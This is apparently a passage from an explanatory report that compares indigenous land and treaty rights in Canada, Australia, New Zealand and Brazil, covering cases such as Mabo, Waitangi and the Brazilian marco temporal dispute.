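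*Legal scholars, academics pitch solutions to BC property rights issue* (So, 2026) reported that by August 2026 legal scholars were proposing remedies that included treaty negotiation and constitutional reform. A Conservative government took office in British Columbia that November. It plans to repeal the province's law on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and has asked the Supreme Court to postpone a case about that law until after the spring 2027 session (Joveski, 2026, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*). The province can repeal the statute with a simple majority, but it cannot amend section 35, on which the Cowichan relied.

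The delay has made the promise far more expensive to keep. In 1860, following Douglas's instruction would have required the colony to set aside a few fields beside a river. The same land now holds warehouses for Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola, whose owners had no part in Moody's purchase.

### Fast-tracking since 2025

Courts have derived a duty to consult from section 35, and since 2025 Ottawa has been trying to do more of this consulting in less time. The Building Canada Act of June 2025 lets the cabinet list projects in the national interest. Listing settles whether a project may go ahead under federal law, leaving only its conditions to be set. Ministers must consult the peoples whose rights a project may affect, but do not need their consent. Nine First Nations in Ontario challenged the act within weeks. In November 2026 the government was introducing Bill C-39, which would set a one-year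 limit for federal decisions once an application is complete. Brown, who belongs to the Gitxaała Nation, argues that speeding up approvals while British Columbia dismantles its framework for settling disputes over rights will reduce certainty for investors.

That is plausible, because judges can still strike down an approval if the consultation was poor. In August 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal struck down the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. The government consulted again and approved the pipeline again ten months later. First Nations went back to court and lost, and companies now ship oil through the pipeline.

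## Australia, which signed no treaty, and New Zealand, which signed one

Neither Australia nor New Zealand has an equivalent of section 35 of Canada's constitution, so their parliaments can take away most indigenous rights by passing an ordinary law. Britain colonised the two countries about fifty years apart but signed a treaty only in New Zealand. Comparing them is about as close as history comes to a test of what a treaty adds. (Sums are in each country's own dollars.)

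### Mabo and native title

Britain treated Australia as land without owners, even in Tasmania, where it fought a war for the island. A research note by the Parliament of Victoria (2025) cites this doctrine, *terra nullius*, as part of the reason Australia has no historical treaties. In 1835 a settler named John Batman tried to make one, and claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres around what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal elders. Governor Richard Bourke declared the deal void within months because, in his view, the Crown already owned the land.

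In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people, from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, sued Queensland for recognition that they owned their land. Queensland tried to end the case in 1985 with a law that extinguished whatever rights they had. The High Court struck that law down four to three because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act of 1975, which overrides state law. In June 1992, a few months after Mabo's death, the Court ruled six to one for the Meriam.

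*Mabo* recognised native title, meaning rights in land that a people holds under its own laws and customs and that survived British annexation. Claimants have to show that they have kept their connection with the land under those laws and that the Crown has not extinguished the title. The Crown could extinguish it simply by granting the land to someone else as private property, and a narrow majority added that it owed no compensation for doing so unless a statute required it. So native title had once existed across the continent, but the Crown had lawfully ended it without compensation in most of the places where people wanted to live.

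The Native Title Act of 1993 set up a process for native title claims. It also confirmed land grants made since 1975 that might have breached the Racial Discrimination Act, with compensation for the native title holders. The Act gave native title holders a right to negotiate before a government allows a mine. If the parties do not agree within six months, either can ask a tribunal to decide. The tribunal has very rarely refused a mine, and it can't award the holders a share of the profits.

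In *Wik* (1996) the High Court ruled four to three that a pastoral lease, which lets a company graze cattle on Crown land, did not necessarily extinguish native title. The two sets of rights could coexist, but the pastoralist's would prevail where they conflicted. Pastoral leases covered about 42% of Australia. Farmers and miners wanted certainty, and the deputy prime minister, Tim Fischer, promised "bucketloads of extinguishment".

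Parliament amended the act in 1998. The amendments listed types of past lease that had permanently extinguished native title, and confirmed mining and other grants that governments had made without negotiating between 1994 and *Wik*. They also let pastoralists take up other kinds of farming without negotiating, and let states replace the right to negotiate on pastoral land with a weaker right to object and be consulted. In March 1999 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination found that these changes favoured other landholders over native title holders, and that the government had made them without Indigenous people's effective participation. The committee urged Australia to suspend the amendments and reopen talks. The government rejected the finding, which the committee had no power to enforce.

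The Racial Discrimination Act had been an effective protection against Queensland because Queensland couldn't change it, but the federal parliament could override its own statute whenever it had the votes.

### What native title controls

Native title now covers more than 40% of Australia. On most of that land it is non-exclusive, so the holders can hunt, camp and hold ceremonies there but cannot keep a cattle company out. Native title holders have exclusive possession of roughly a seventh of the country, but even there the Crown usually owns the minerals and the holders cannot veto mining.

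In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. People had used one of the shelters for about 46,000 years. Archaeologists had found a roughly 4,000-year-old belt of plaited human hair there, and its DNA linked it to the land's present owners.

The destruction was legal because a minister had given Rio Tinto permission in 2013 under a state law from 1972. Archaeologists made their most important finds the next year, but the law had no procedure for reconsidering the permission. It let the company appeal against a refusal but did not let the traditional owners appeal against an approval. A court had recognised the owners' native title in 2015, but they had signed an agreement with Rio Tinto that limited their right to object.

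A parliamentary inquiry heard that Rio Tinto had considered four designs for the pit. Three would have spared the shelters, but the company had not told the owners about them. The design it chose gave access to iron ore worth about $135 million, less than 1% of its underlying earnings that year. That small gain was enough because destroying the shelters seemed to carry no penalty. But after an outcry among investors and the public, the chief executive and two other senior managers left.

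Western Australia brought in a stricter heritage law on 1 July 2023. Farmers protested against the paperwork, and the government announced its repeal five weeks later. The state went back to its 1972 act with some changes, including a right for native title holders to seek a review of a minister's decision.

Aboriginal landowners in the Northern Territory have more control, which comes from an ordinary federal statute of 1976 rather than from a treaty or *Mabo*. The statute has given them freehold title to about half of the territory. They can refuse to let companies explore for minerals there, unless the federal government overrides them in the national interest.

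### Paying for extinguishment: Yunupingu

In the late 1960s the federal government let a company mine bauxite on the Gove Peninsula, in the far north of that territory. The Yolngu people who lived there sued, and lost in 1971 when a judge held that Australian law did not recognise native title. Galarrwuy Yunupingu had interpreted for the elders in that case. In 2019, as leader of the Gumatj clan, he brought a new claim over the mine for up to $700 million.

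Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property. The government argued that this rule did not apply in the territories, and that ending native title took nothing from its holders because the Crown had always been able to extinguish it. The High Court rejected both arguments in *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (March 2025), two years after Yunupingu died.

The ruling matters most in the Northern Territory, which the federal government ran directly from 1911 to 1978. State governments extinguished native title over farms and cities with a far larger population, but the just-terms rule does not bind them, and they generally still owe nothing for native title they extinguished before 1975.

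The High Court did not set an amount for the Gumatj. An earlier case about 127 hectares in the small town of Timber Creek gives an idea of how courts might calculate one. In 2019 the Court awarded:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Half the freehold value of the land | $320,250 |
| Simple interest | $910,100 |
| Cultural loss | $1,300,000 |
| Total | $2,530,350 |

The Court valued the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples' rights at half the freehold value because they were non-exclusive. It awarded simple interest, which the Sioux also received for the Black Hills. Half of the total award was for cultural loss, which the Sioux award did not cover.

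### The Voice referendum

In 2017 an assembly of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander delegates at Uluru asked for a constitutional "Voice", to be followed by treaties and truth-telling. Anthony Albanese's Labor government put the Voice to a referendum on 14 October 2023. The Voice could have made representations to parliament and the government on matters relating to Indigenous people. Parliament would have decided its membership and powers and could have ignored its advice. The Voice would therefore have been weaker than a duty to consult, but no government could have abolished it without another referendum.

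An amendment needs a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. The Voice won neither.

| | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 46 | 54 |
| New South Wales | 41 | 59 |
| Tasmania | 41 | 59 |
| Western Australia | 37 | 63 |
| South Australia | 36 | 64 |
| Queensland | 32 | 68 |
| Northern Territory | 40 | 60 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 61 | 39 |
| Australia | 40 | 60 |

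Supporters mostly blamed the proposal's defeat on the Liberal and National parties, which campaigned against it, and on false claims online, such as that people would lose their homes. Opponents replied that voters had understood the proposal well enough and disliked it. Senator Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, who is Warlpiri, argued that it would divide Australians by race, and the No campaign also complained that the government had given too few details. Some Aboriginal opponents, including Senator Lidia Thorpe, objected that an advisory body was too weak and wanted a treaty first. Yes generally won by large margins at polling places in remote Aboriginal communities.

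In a survey by Nicholas Biddle and colleagues at the Australian National University, No voters most often cited fear of division as their reason. About three-quarters of them still thought Indigenous people should have a say in matters that affect them. These findings fit the opponents' account better than one based on misinformation or simple hostility. There is also historical evidence for the supporters' account, because no Australian referendum has ever succeeded when a major party opposed it. But parties tend to oppose proposals they expect to fail, so this record doesn't show that opposition from the Liberals and Nationals was decisive.

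### Two treaty laws and their repeal

State parliaments could act without a referendum. In May 2023 Queensland passed a law to prepare for treaty talks and hold an inquiry into its history, with the support of the conservative opposition. The opposition leader, David Crisafulli, dropped that support days after voters rejected the Voice. His party won the election of October 2024 and repealed the law about a month later, by adding clauses to a bill about Brisbane's Olympic Games. Congress had used much the same method at Oak Flat. The law had lasted eighteen months, and no treaty talks had begun.

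Victoria got much further. It began preparing in 2016, and the legal scholars Hamilton and Hobbs describe a phase from 2020 to 2024 devoted mainly to building institutions for the negotiations. In November 2025, the state and the elected First Peoples' Assembly signed the first treaty between any Australian government and First Peoples, as Harry Hobbs explains in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty*.

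The companion act to Victoria's treaty set up Gellung Warl, a permanent body with three parts: an Assembly that represents Aboriginal Victorians, an office that monitors the government's performance, and another that continues the work of a truth-telling commission. The treaty did not transfer land or include a veto. ANTAR's *Treaty in Vic Factsheet* (2026) describes Gellung Warl's role as advising the government and parliament, and says the state expected to negotiate further treaties with individual nations.

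The Liberal and National parties had promised to repeal the act within 100 days of taking office, arguing that it was not the best way to improve Indigenous people's lives (National Indigenous Times' *Victorian Opposition vows to scrap Treaty within 100 days if elected*). They would replace the 33-member Assembly with a government department and an advisory body. The advisory body would have no permanent basis in law, and its members would not be elected (AAP's *treaty on election ballot as opposition vow tear down*). The new Liberal leader, Jess Wilson, defended the plan as a way to get "actual outcomes" in areas such as health (National Indigenous Times' *New Victorian Liberal leader reaffirms party’s plan to abolish Treaty*). Jill Gallagher, a Gunditjmara elder, called it another case of "decisions being made without us" (National Indigenous Times' *Victorian Opposition’s plan to repeal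 Treaty branded 'deeply hurtful and disrespectful'*).

On 28 November 2026 Wilson's coalition won the election with at least 62 of the 88 seats in the lower house. It plans to scrap the treaty within three months, which would end it little more than a year after it began. One Nation, a party to the coalition's right, will probably hold the balance of power in the upper house, and the pollster Tony Barry expects the repeal to "sail through" with Labor too weak to resist (The Queenslander's *Premier launches laws blitz buoyed by election record* (2026)).

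Repealing one act won't remove the Treaty Authority or the Self-Determination Fund, because other acts provide for them. The Authority is an independent umpire for negotiations, and the Fund is a charitable trust meant to be permanent. Taking back money that already belongs to a trust may be harder than abolishing an advisory body.

The lawyer Jabri Markwell (2026), in *Jess Wilson plans to repeal the Treaty*, argues that repeal without First Nations' support could breach racial discrimination law. The 1975 act would then again protect Indigenous people against a state, as it did when Queensland tried to take the Meriam's land. But a court may be less willing to find discrimination when a state closes a political institution than when it takes land.

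Hobbs (2025), in *Victoria’s groundbreaking treaty could reshape Australia’s relationship with First Peoples*, says the long preparation gave the government time to understand what a treaty involves. Over the same period, the opposition coalition went from voting for the Treaty Authority in 2022 to withdrawing its support for a treaty in January 2024, after the referendum.

Neither state stood to gain land by repeal. The governing parties gained votes, or expected to, and lost almost nothing by breaking the promise. This fits the commitment problem only if votes count as a gain, but counting them makes the explanation harder to disprove, because politicians can nearly always expect some votes from breaking a promise.

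### Waitangi: two texts and a change in numbers

Māori were the stronger side when the Treaty of Waitangi was signed on 6 February 1840. They numbered about 80,000, compared with perhaps 2,000 settlers, and William Hobson, who negotiated for the Crown, had very few troops. About 540 chiefs eventually signed, and nearly all of them signed the Māori text, which the missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated overnight.

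In the English text the chiefs gave the Crown "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", while in the Māori text they gave it *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, a word missionaries had made from "governor". The English text guaranteed Māori possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori text guaranteed them *tino rangatiratanga*, full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures. The Crown also obtained the first right to buy any land Māori wished to sell, and Māori received the rights of British subjects.

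The English text describes property rights under British sovereignty, whereas the Māori text is closer to an agreement that a governor would control the settlers while the chiefs continued to rule their own people. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty, concluded in 2014 that the northern chiefs who signed had not ceded sovereignty. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon maintains that the Crown is sovereign (Rātana, 2026, *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi*).

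By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. The settlers had their own parliament, and most Māori could not vote for it because they owned land in common. The Crown went to war in Taranaki in 1860 over a disputed purchase and invaded the Waikato in 1863. Roughly as the commitment problem predicts, the Treaty held imperfectly while Māori could have driven the settlers out, and failed within a few years of settlers outnumbering them.

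| Period | How Māori lost land | Māori share of the North Island at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1860 | Sales to the Crown | about 80% |
| 1860–1890 | Confiscation, then sales under individual title | about 40% |
| 1890–1920 | Further government buying | under 20% |

By 1864 the Crown had bought nearly all of the South Island. Its largest purchase was from Ngāi Tahu in 1848, when it paid £2,000 for about 13.5 million acres, or roughly a thirtieth of a penny per acre. Ngāi Tahu understood that they would keep generous reserves, but officials marked out 6,359 acres.

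The wartime confiscations covered more than 3 million acres, including the land of some Māori who had fought for the Crown. The government later returned or paid for about half, but the land or money often went to people other than the original owners. The Native Land Court, which opened in 1865, did more lasting damage. It replaced a tribe's common ownership with titles in the names of individuals, at first no more than ten for each block. These owners could sell without asking the rest of the tribe. They had to pay for surveys and for weeks of attendance at distant hearings, and many sold land to cover the debts. The Dawes Act had much the same effect in the United States two decades later.

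The courts did not help Māori. In 1848 Ngāti Toa gave land at Porirua to the Church of England for a school, which the church never built. Wi Parata, a Māori member of parliament, sued for the land's return. In *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice James Prendergast ruled against him. Prendergast called the Treaty "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty because, in his view, Māori had no government capable of ceding it. For most of the next century, judges treated the Treaty as having no legal force of its own.

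### The Tribunal and the settlements

In 1975 thousands of Māori marched the length of the North Island to protest against further loss of land. Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal that October and at first confined it to new breaches. Since 1985 the Tribunal has been able to investigate breaches dating back to 1840, but in almost all cases it can only recommend a remedy.

Courts apply the Treaty mainly where Parliament has written it into a statute. In 1986 the government was about to transfer a large part of the Crown's land to state-owned companies, under a law that barred it from acting inconsistently with "the principles of the Treaty". The New Zealand Māori Council sued, and the next year the Court of Appeal stopped the transfers until the government had protected Māori claims to the land, which gave the government a strong reason to settle them. The court compared the Treaty to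 a partnership in which each side must act in good faith.

Ngāi Tahu had been protesting since 1849. In 1998 they received an apology, some valued sites and $170 million. One common estimate of their losses is more than $12 billion, so the money covered at most 1.4%. Other settlements are also usually estimated at 1% or 2% of losses. All the settlements together total somewhat under $3 billion. These percentages are rough because they depend on what the land would have earned over 150 years in Māori hands, but the settlements are not close to full compensation on any plausible estimate.

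Ngāi Tahu and Waikato-Tainui, who settled first, worried that later claimants would get better terms. They therefore negotiated a clause that pays them about 16% and 17%, respectively, of the value of all settlements once the total passes $1 billion in 1994 dollars. The clause has since brought each of them hundreds of millions of dollars more. Ngāi Tahu has also invested well and now has assets of around $2 billion.

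### The Treaty Principles Bill and the 2026 election

Because the Treaty's legal force depends so much on statutes, a government can weaken it without changing its text. After the 2023 election, Luxon's National Party governed with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. ACT holds that the chiefs ceded sovereignty completely and that the Treaty doesn't justify different rights for Māori. Its Treaty Principles Bill would have defined the principles in law as the sovereignty of Parliament, equal rights for everyone, and protection for the rights Māori held in 1840 only where a settlement recognises them.

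Around 42,000 people protested at Parliament in November 2024. The select committee received some 300,000 submissions, about 90% of them opposed. National had agreed to support the bill only at its first reading, and in April 2025 Parliament voted it down 112 to 11.

Other changes went ahead. According to Rātana, the government abolished the Māori Health Authority, removed the main Treaty duties from child protection law, and set a stricter test for Māori title to the foreshore and seabed. Most of these changes came from National's agreements with its coalition partners. The government also set out to rewrite or remove references to the Treaty in 19 laws. In July 2026 the Waitangi Tribunal recommended that it pause this work immediately (Tukaki (2026), in *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*). By September the government had brought three new bills on Treaty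 references (Tukaki (2026), in *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH*).

The attempt at open repeal failed by a hundred votes, but the Treaty's protections continued to erode. A single bill with a clear aim gave people something to march against, whereas it is much harder to organise a march about the wording of 19 statutes, even if the combined effect is similar. New Zealand First defends the rewriting by arguing that vague principles let courts keep expanding the Treaty, and that Parliament should spell out specific duties instead. Specific duties can be easier to enforce, as the Nunavut Agreement showed, but only if Parliament replaces the general clause with a duty rather than simply deleting it.

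The election of November 2026 left the three governing parties with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. They need the centrist Opportunity Party, which won seven seats (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). If Luxon can't reach a deal, New Zealand will have to vote again, according to CNA's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls just short of majority* (2026).

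The Opportunity Party has promised to restore the Treaty provisions and reverse the foreshore changes (Tukaki, *Resetting the Relationship*, 2026). But the five conditions in its *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (2026) cover prices, political donations, health, fishing and climate, not the Treaty, so the party could give up its Treaty promises in a coalition deal and still meet all five conditions.

Māori leaders disagree about how much this matters. In *'Another long three years'* (Rātana, 2026), Tureiti Moxon, who chairs a Māori health provider, accuses the government of making the Treaty "pretty much null and void". Bayden Barber, chair of the Ngāti Kahungunu tribe, wants Māori to get into government and control spending, and to rely less on the state. The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (2026) reported that at least nine new Māori members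 were expected to enter Parliament, based on preliminary results.

### Whether the treaty protected land

Indigenous Australians have kept or recovered far more land by area than Māori. They have some form of legal right over about half of Australia, while Māori land makes up about 5% of New Zealand. But settlers wanted nearly all of New Zealand's lowlands for farms and never wanted most of the Australian desert. Native title is scarce in Australia's fertile south-east. The value of the land explains this pattern much better than whether a treaty was signed.

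The Treaty made the Crown buy land that it would have taken without payment in Australia. This was only a small benefit to Ngāi Tahu because the Crown paid them so little, but the deeds of sale later proved useful as evidence of what officials had promised.

The Treaty's larger effect came more than a century later, in the claims it allowed Māori to bring. In Australia, native title claimants have to prove an unbroken connection with the land, so the peoples whom settlers drove out most thoroughly tend to recover least. The Yorta Yorta, from the Murray River, lost in 2002 after a trial judge found that the "tide of history" had washed away their traditional laws. Māori claimants don't have this problem, because they can claim the loss of their land as a breach of the Treaty. The Treaty also supports claims about language, health and fisheries that native title does not cover.

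Some of this difference probably comes from population share. Māori are about 18% of New Zealand's population and have had reserved seats in Parliament since 1867. Indigenous Australians are about 4% of Australia's and belong to hundreds of peoples. Comparing only two countries cannot separate the effect of the Treaty from the effect of Māori being a larger share of voters.

Tūhoe, in the forested hills of Te Urewera, was one of the New Zealand tribes that never signed the Treaty. The Crown confiscated much of its best land in 1866, as it did with tribes that had signed. In 2013 the Crown agreed a settlement with Tūhoe worth about $170 million, the same as Ngāi Tahu's original sum. A chief's signature in 1840 seems to have made little difference to what his people lost or later recovered. The Treaty became useful to all Māori, including Tūhoe, once they had enough political strength to make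 Parliament and the courts apply it.

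## Brazil: demarcating indigenous territories, and peoples who refuse contact

Since 1988, Brazil's constitution has promised indigenous peoples the land they traditionally occupy, though the country has no equivalent of the Treaty of Waitangi. About 1.7 million Brazilians, less than 1% of the population, are indigenous, according to AFP's *Top Brazil court rejects indigenous land-limits law* (2025). With so few votes, they depend heavily on the courts and on whoever is president.

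### From a constitutional right to a registered title

Article 231 of the constitution recognises indigenous peoples' "original rights" to land, meaning rights older than the Brazilian state. These rights cover the places where they live, hunt and farm, and whatever else they need to maintain their environment and culture. The federal government owns the land, but they have permanent possession and sole use of its soil, rivers and lakes. Nobody can buy the land, and private titles to it are void. Congress can authorise mines and dams there after hearing the people affected, who have no veto over these projects.

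Demarcation is the procedure for identifying and marking the boundaries of an indigenous territory. In law it only records a right that already exists, but a people whose land has not been demarcated will struggle to get the police to remove a rancher from it.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Study and proposed boundaries | A team from Funai, the federal indigenous agency, led by an anthropologist | Often missed by years |
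| Objections | Landowners, towns and states | 90 days after publication |
| Declaration | The justice minister | 30 days |
| Marking the boundary on the ground | Funai | None |
| Approval by decree | The president | None |
| Registration as federal land | Funai | 30 days |

The constitution gave the government five years, until October 1993, to demarcate all indigenous territories. Around 500 territories now have presidential approval or an equivalent status. They cover about 107 million hectares, an eighth of the country, and some 98% of that area is in the Amazon. *Lula 4* (Harari, 2026) reports that another 74 need only the president's signature and that hundreds more are at earlier stages. The Indigenous Missionary Council (Cimi), which is linked to the Catholic Church, counts more than 800 unfinished claims. Officials have not begun to study over 500 of them.

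Brazil's promise to demarcate indigenous territories had a deadline, like the promises Canada kept in Nunavut, but Brazil's government faced no penalty for missing it. A president who opposes demarcation can stop signing approvals without repealing anything. Jair Bolsonaro promised before his election not to demarcate another centimetre, and approved no territories between 2019 and 2022. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had approved 20 and declared 22 more by November 2026. Kapôt Nhĩnore, a 362,243-hectare territory where the Kayapó leader Raoni was born, was declared that month (EconoTimes' *Brazil Declares 362,243 Hectares in Indigenous Land Claim* (2026)) but still awaits Lula's approval.

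### The argument for a cutoff date

Most of the unfinished claims are outside the Amazon, in places where farmers already hold the land. The farmers' representatives want a temporal cutoff (*marco temporal*), under which a people can claim only land that it occupied, or that was already under dispute, on 5 October 1988, when the constitution took effect.

Supporters say the cutoff protects owners from claims they knew nothing about when they bought their property, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brazil's Supreme Court votes to affirm Indigenous land rights* (2025). Their complaint is serious because many families have farmed for generations on deeds that a state government sold them. Under article 231 as written, they could lose the land and be paid only for buildings and other improvements. Without a cutoff, a buyer cannot easily tell which farms a future Funai study will include.

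Opponents answer that many peoples were absent in 1988 because someone had driven them out. In the early twentieth century, settlers and colonisation companies in the southern state of Santa Catarina paid armed gangs to hunt the Xokleng people. The government later confined the survivors to a reserve and then reduced it. Under the cutoff, a title that resulted from an expulsion would be safer if the expulsion had been more complete. The Yorta Yorta lost their case in Australia in much the same way.

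The exception for land under dispute helps less than it seems. Until 1988 the law treated indigenous people as wards of the state, so they could hardly sue for their land without Funai, which had sometimes moved them itself. The exception would also lead to lawsuits over who was disputing what in 1988, which weakens the claim that a cutoff would bring certainty.

Much of the dispute is about who should pay for land titles that the government should never have sold. If the government pays, an indigenous people can recover its land without ruining the farmers. In September 2024 the federal and state governments agreed to pay about 146 million reais (some $27 million) to ranchers on Ñande Ru Marangatu, a Guarani Kaiowá territory of 9,300 hectares near the Paraguayan border. Lula had approved the territory in 2005, but litigation blocked it for 19 years. The ranchers left within weeks.

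### The Supreme Court against Congress

The cutoff came from a case that indigenous people won. In 2009 the Supreme Court (STF) upheld the demarcation of Raposa Serra do Sol, 1.7 million hectares on the Venezuelan border, as one continuous territory, and rice farmers had to leave. But the lead opinion used 5 October 1988 as the date for judging occupation, and the court attached 19 conditions, including a ban on enlarging territories already demarcated. In 2013 the court said that the conditions did not formally bind other cases, but the next year a panel of its justices used the cutoff to annul the demarcation of Guyraroká, another Guarani Kaiowá territory.

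The full court rejected the cutoff in September 2023, by nine votes to two, in a case about Xokleng land. It reasoned that indigenous rights predate the state and that demarcation only declares them, as the Amazonian indigenous federation Coiab (2025) explains in a legal note. In return, the court widened compensation, so that the state would owe buyers payment for the land itself if it had wrongly sold them the land and could not resettle them.

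Within a week, the Senate passed a bill restoring the cutoff. Lula vetoed most of it, but Congress overrode him in December, by 321 votes to 137 in the Chamber of Deputies, and the bill became Law 14.701. Three parties asked the court to confirm the law, while the national indigenous organisation Apib and its allies asked the court to strike it down.

Justice Gilmar Mendes, who oversaw the cases, left the law in force and in August 2024 opened a conciliation commission of politicians, officials, landowners and indigenous delegates. Apib walked out that month because it objected to negotiating over constitutional rights while the law it was challenging still applied. The commission continued without it. Mendes dropped a provision in an early draft that would have opened indigenous land to mining, but the disputed compensation for settlers remained, according to EHN's *Brazil retreats on Indigenous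 mining plan, but land rights fight drags on*.

In December 2025 the court rejected the cutoff again, with only Justice André Mendonça voting to uphold it (Mayer Brown's *Brazil’s Supreme Court Concludes Ruling on the Indigenous Time Limit Doctrine* (2026)). The majority relied on the court's 2023 ruling and on judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. It also held that the government had violated the constitution by missing the 1993 deadline, and gave the government 180 days to begin interim measures, such as publishing a list of all land claims. The measures apply until Congress passes its own law on the subject.

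Other parts of the ruling may slow demarcation. Occupants can stay until the government has paid the undisputed part of their compensation, so a people may have to wait for their land until the federal budget covers it. The published decision of the STF (2025) also treats improvements as made in good faith until the minister declares the boundaries. A rancher can therefore build a barn inside Funai's proposed boundaries, knowing where they are, and still be compensated for it. Unfinished demarcations must follow the new law's procedures from now on. Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026) reports that Indigenous organisations also say the ruling loosened the duty of prior consultation, although the court struck down a clause that allowed some projects without consultation.

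Appeals against these parts of the ruling reached the court in mid-2026. A justice suspended the vote on 14 August by asking for more time (Brasil de Fato, *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal*, 2026), and the court had still not decided the appeals at the end of November. On 13 August, the court had confirmed a 24-month deadline for Congress to regulate how indigenous peoples take part in legal mining on their land, according to Brasil de Fato's *STF manda Congresso regulamentar mineração em terra indígena em até dois anos* (2026).

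On 9 December 2025, days before the ruling, the Senate voted 52 to 15 to write the cutoff into the constitution (Arab News' *Brazil moves closer to curbing Indigenous land claims in constitution*). APIB (2025) objects that the amendment would also make non-indigenous titles permanent. The amendment was still before the Chamber in October 2026, according to Ventura Fernández (2026), in *Por que e como a PEC 48/2023, que institui o marco temporal*. It needs 308 of the Chamber's 513 votes, fewer than the 321 that overrode Lula's vetoes, and a president cannot veto an amendment.

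The court could still strike it down. Some clauses of the constitution are entrenched, so even an amendment may not abolish them, and six of the ten justices voted to place indigenous land rights among them (Reuters, *Brazil's Supreme Court votes to affirm Indigenous land rights*, 2025). Opponents of demarcation would then have to change the court. *Brazil's Congress's shift to the right could change Latin America's powerhouse* (Savarese, 2026) reports that many of the members of Congress who take their seats in February 2027 want to do that. The Senate can remove a justice by a two-thirds vote.

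Lula won re-election on 25 October 2026 against Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, who had promised to halt demarcation, according to the campaign group Amazon Watch's *Lula Wins Brazil Election, but Far-Right Congress Threatens Amazon and Indigenous Rights* (2026). Bolsonaro's Liberal Party became the largest in both houses of Congress (Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Indigenous, environmental groups warn far-right gains in Brazil’s Congress threaten protections*). Lula can approve the 74 waiting territories by himself, and Apib asked him to sign nearly all of them by the end of the year. Finishing them now would probably help, because taking back a registered territory is harder than leaving a claim unsigned. But his signature wouldn't make them entirely safe, since in June the Chamber fast-tracked a bill to suspend his demarcation decrees in Santa Catarina (Abrão (2026), in *Projeto que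 suspende demarcação de terras indígenas em SC avança na Câmara*).

### Does full title keep outsiders out?

Satellite images of deforestation are one way to test how much that last signature protects indigenous land, because outsiders make most of the large clearings there. Simply comparing indigenous territories with the rest of the Amazon would be misleading, since many territories are remote and would have kept their trees anyway.

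Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi dealt with this problem in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020). They compared forest just inside each territory's border with forest just outside it, where soil, rainfall and distance to roads are nearly the same. They made this comparison before and after presidential approval, using images from 1982 to 2016, a period in which 245 territories were approved. If clearing falls inside the border after approval but not outside it, approval is the likeliest cause. Baragwanath and Bayi found that deforestation fell by roughly two-thirds in fully approved territories, with no reliable effect in territories at earlier stages.

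The method works only if the timing of approval was unrelated to local deforestation. If presidents tended to sign when deforestation on a frontier was already slowing, the method would overstate the effect of approval. The result also applies only to land near borders, where pressure is greatest, and not to the interior.

Other studies mostly agree, with one important exception. Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found that demarcating indigenous communities' land in the Amazon under a single government programme had no effect on forest cover, even where communities also received help with surveillance. Many of those communities were under little pressure at the time, so there may have been little clearing to prevent. In the Atlantic Forest, where farms surround most territories, Rayna Benzeev and colleagues (2023) found that forest cover grew by about 0.8% a year after formal title,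 compared with land still waiting for it. Together, the two studies suggest that title affects forest cover most where outsiders want the land.

The kind of land title also matters. Benedict Probst and colleagues (2020) found that when Brazil gave individual deeds to small and medium-sized farmers in the Amazon, those farmers cleared more forest. Unlike indigenous peoples, they could sell the land they cleared.

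### The Yanomami: a valid title and 20,000 miners

Since 1992, the Yanomami and Ye'kwana peoples have had full title to 9.6 million hectares on the Venezuelan border, an area slightly larger than Portugal. As many as 40,000 miners had entered during a gold rush in the late 1980s, when malaria and other diseases killed more than a tenth of the Yanomami in Brazil. The government removed most of the miners around the time of demarcation.

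Miners came back in large numbers in the late 2010s, as the price of gold rose and the government withdrew. Bolsonaro wanted to legalise mining on indigenous land, and under him Funai and the environmental police lost staff and funding. By 2022 the Yanomami association Hutukara estimated that there were 20,000 miners in the territory. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ordered the government to expel invaders from this territory and six others, but the government carried out only brief raids. As in *Worcester*, the peoples had the law and a judgment on their side, but the officials who had to enforce the judgment did not want to.

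Miners muddied the rivers, scared off game and left pools of water where mosquitoes bred. They also took over airstrips that nurses used, and clinics closed. The news site Sumaúma counted 570 deaths of young children from preventable causes in four years.

Deforestation data would show almost none of this. Hutukara measured about 5,000 hectares of mining damage at the end of 2022, which is 0.05% of the territory, so the Yanomami title would look like a near-perfect success if protection were judged by tree cover.

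Lula's government declared a health emergency in January 2023. It closed the airspace, burned the miners' planes and dredges, and cut off their fuel. Most of the miners left within months. Some returned later that year when the armed forces scaled back their operations, so in 2024 the government opened a permanent command office in Boa Vista, the nearest city. It has since reported that active mining is down by more than 90%. Recorded deaths from all causes fell from 213 in the first half of 2023 to 155 in the first half of 2024. The full-year figure for 2023 was slightly higher than for 2022, perhaps because reopened clinics were recording deaths that would previously have gone uncounted.

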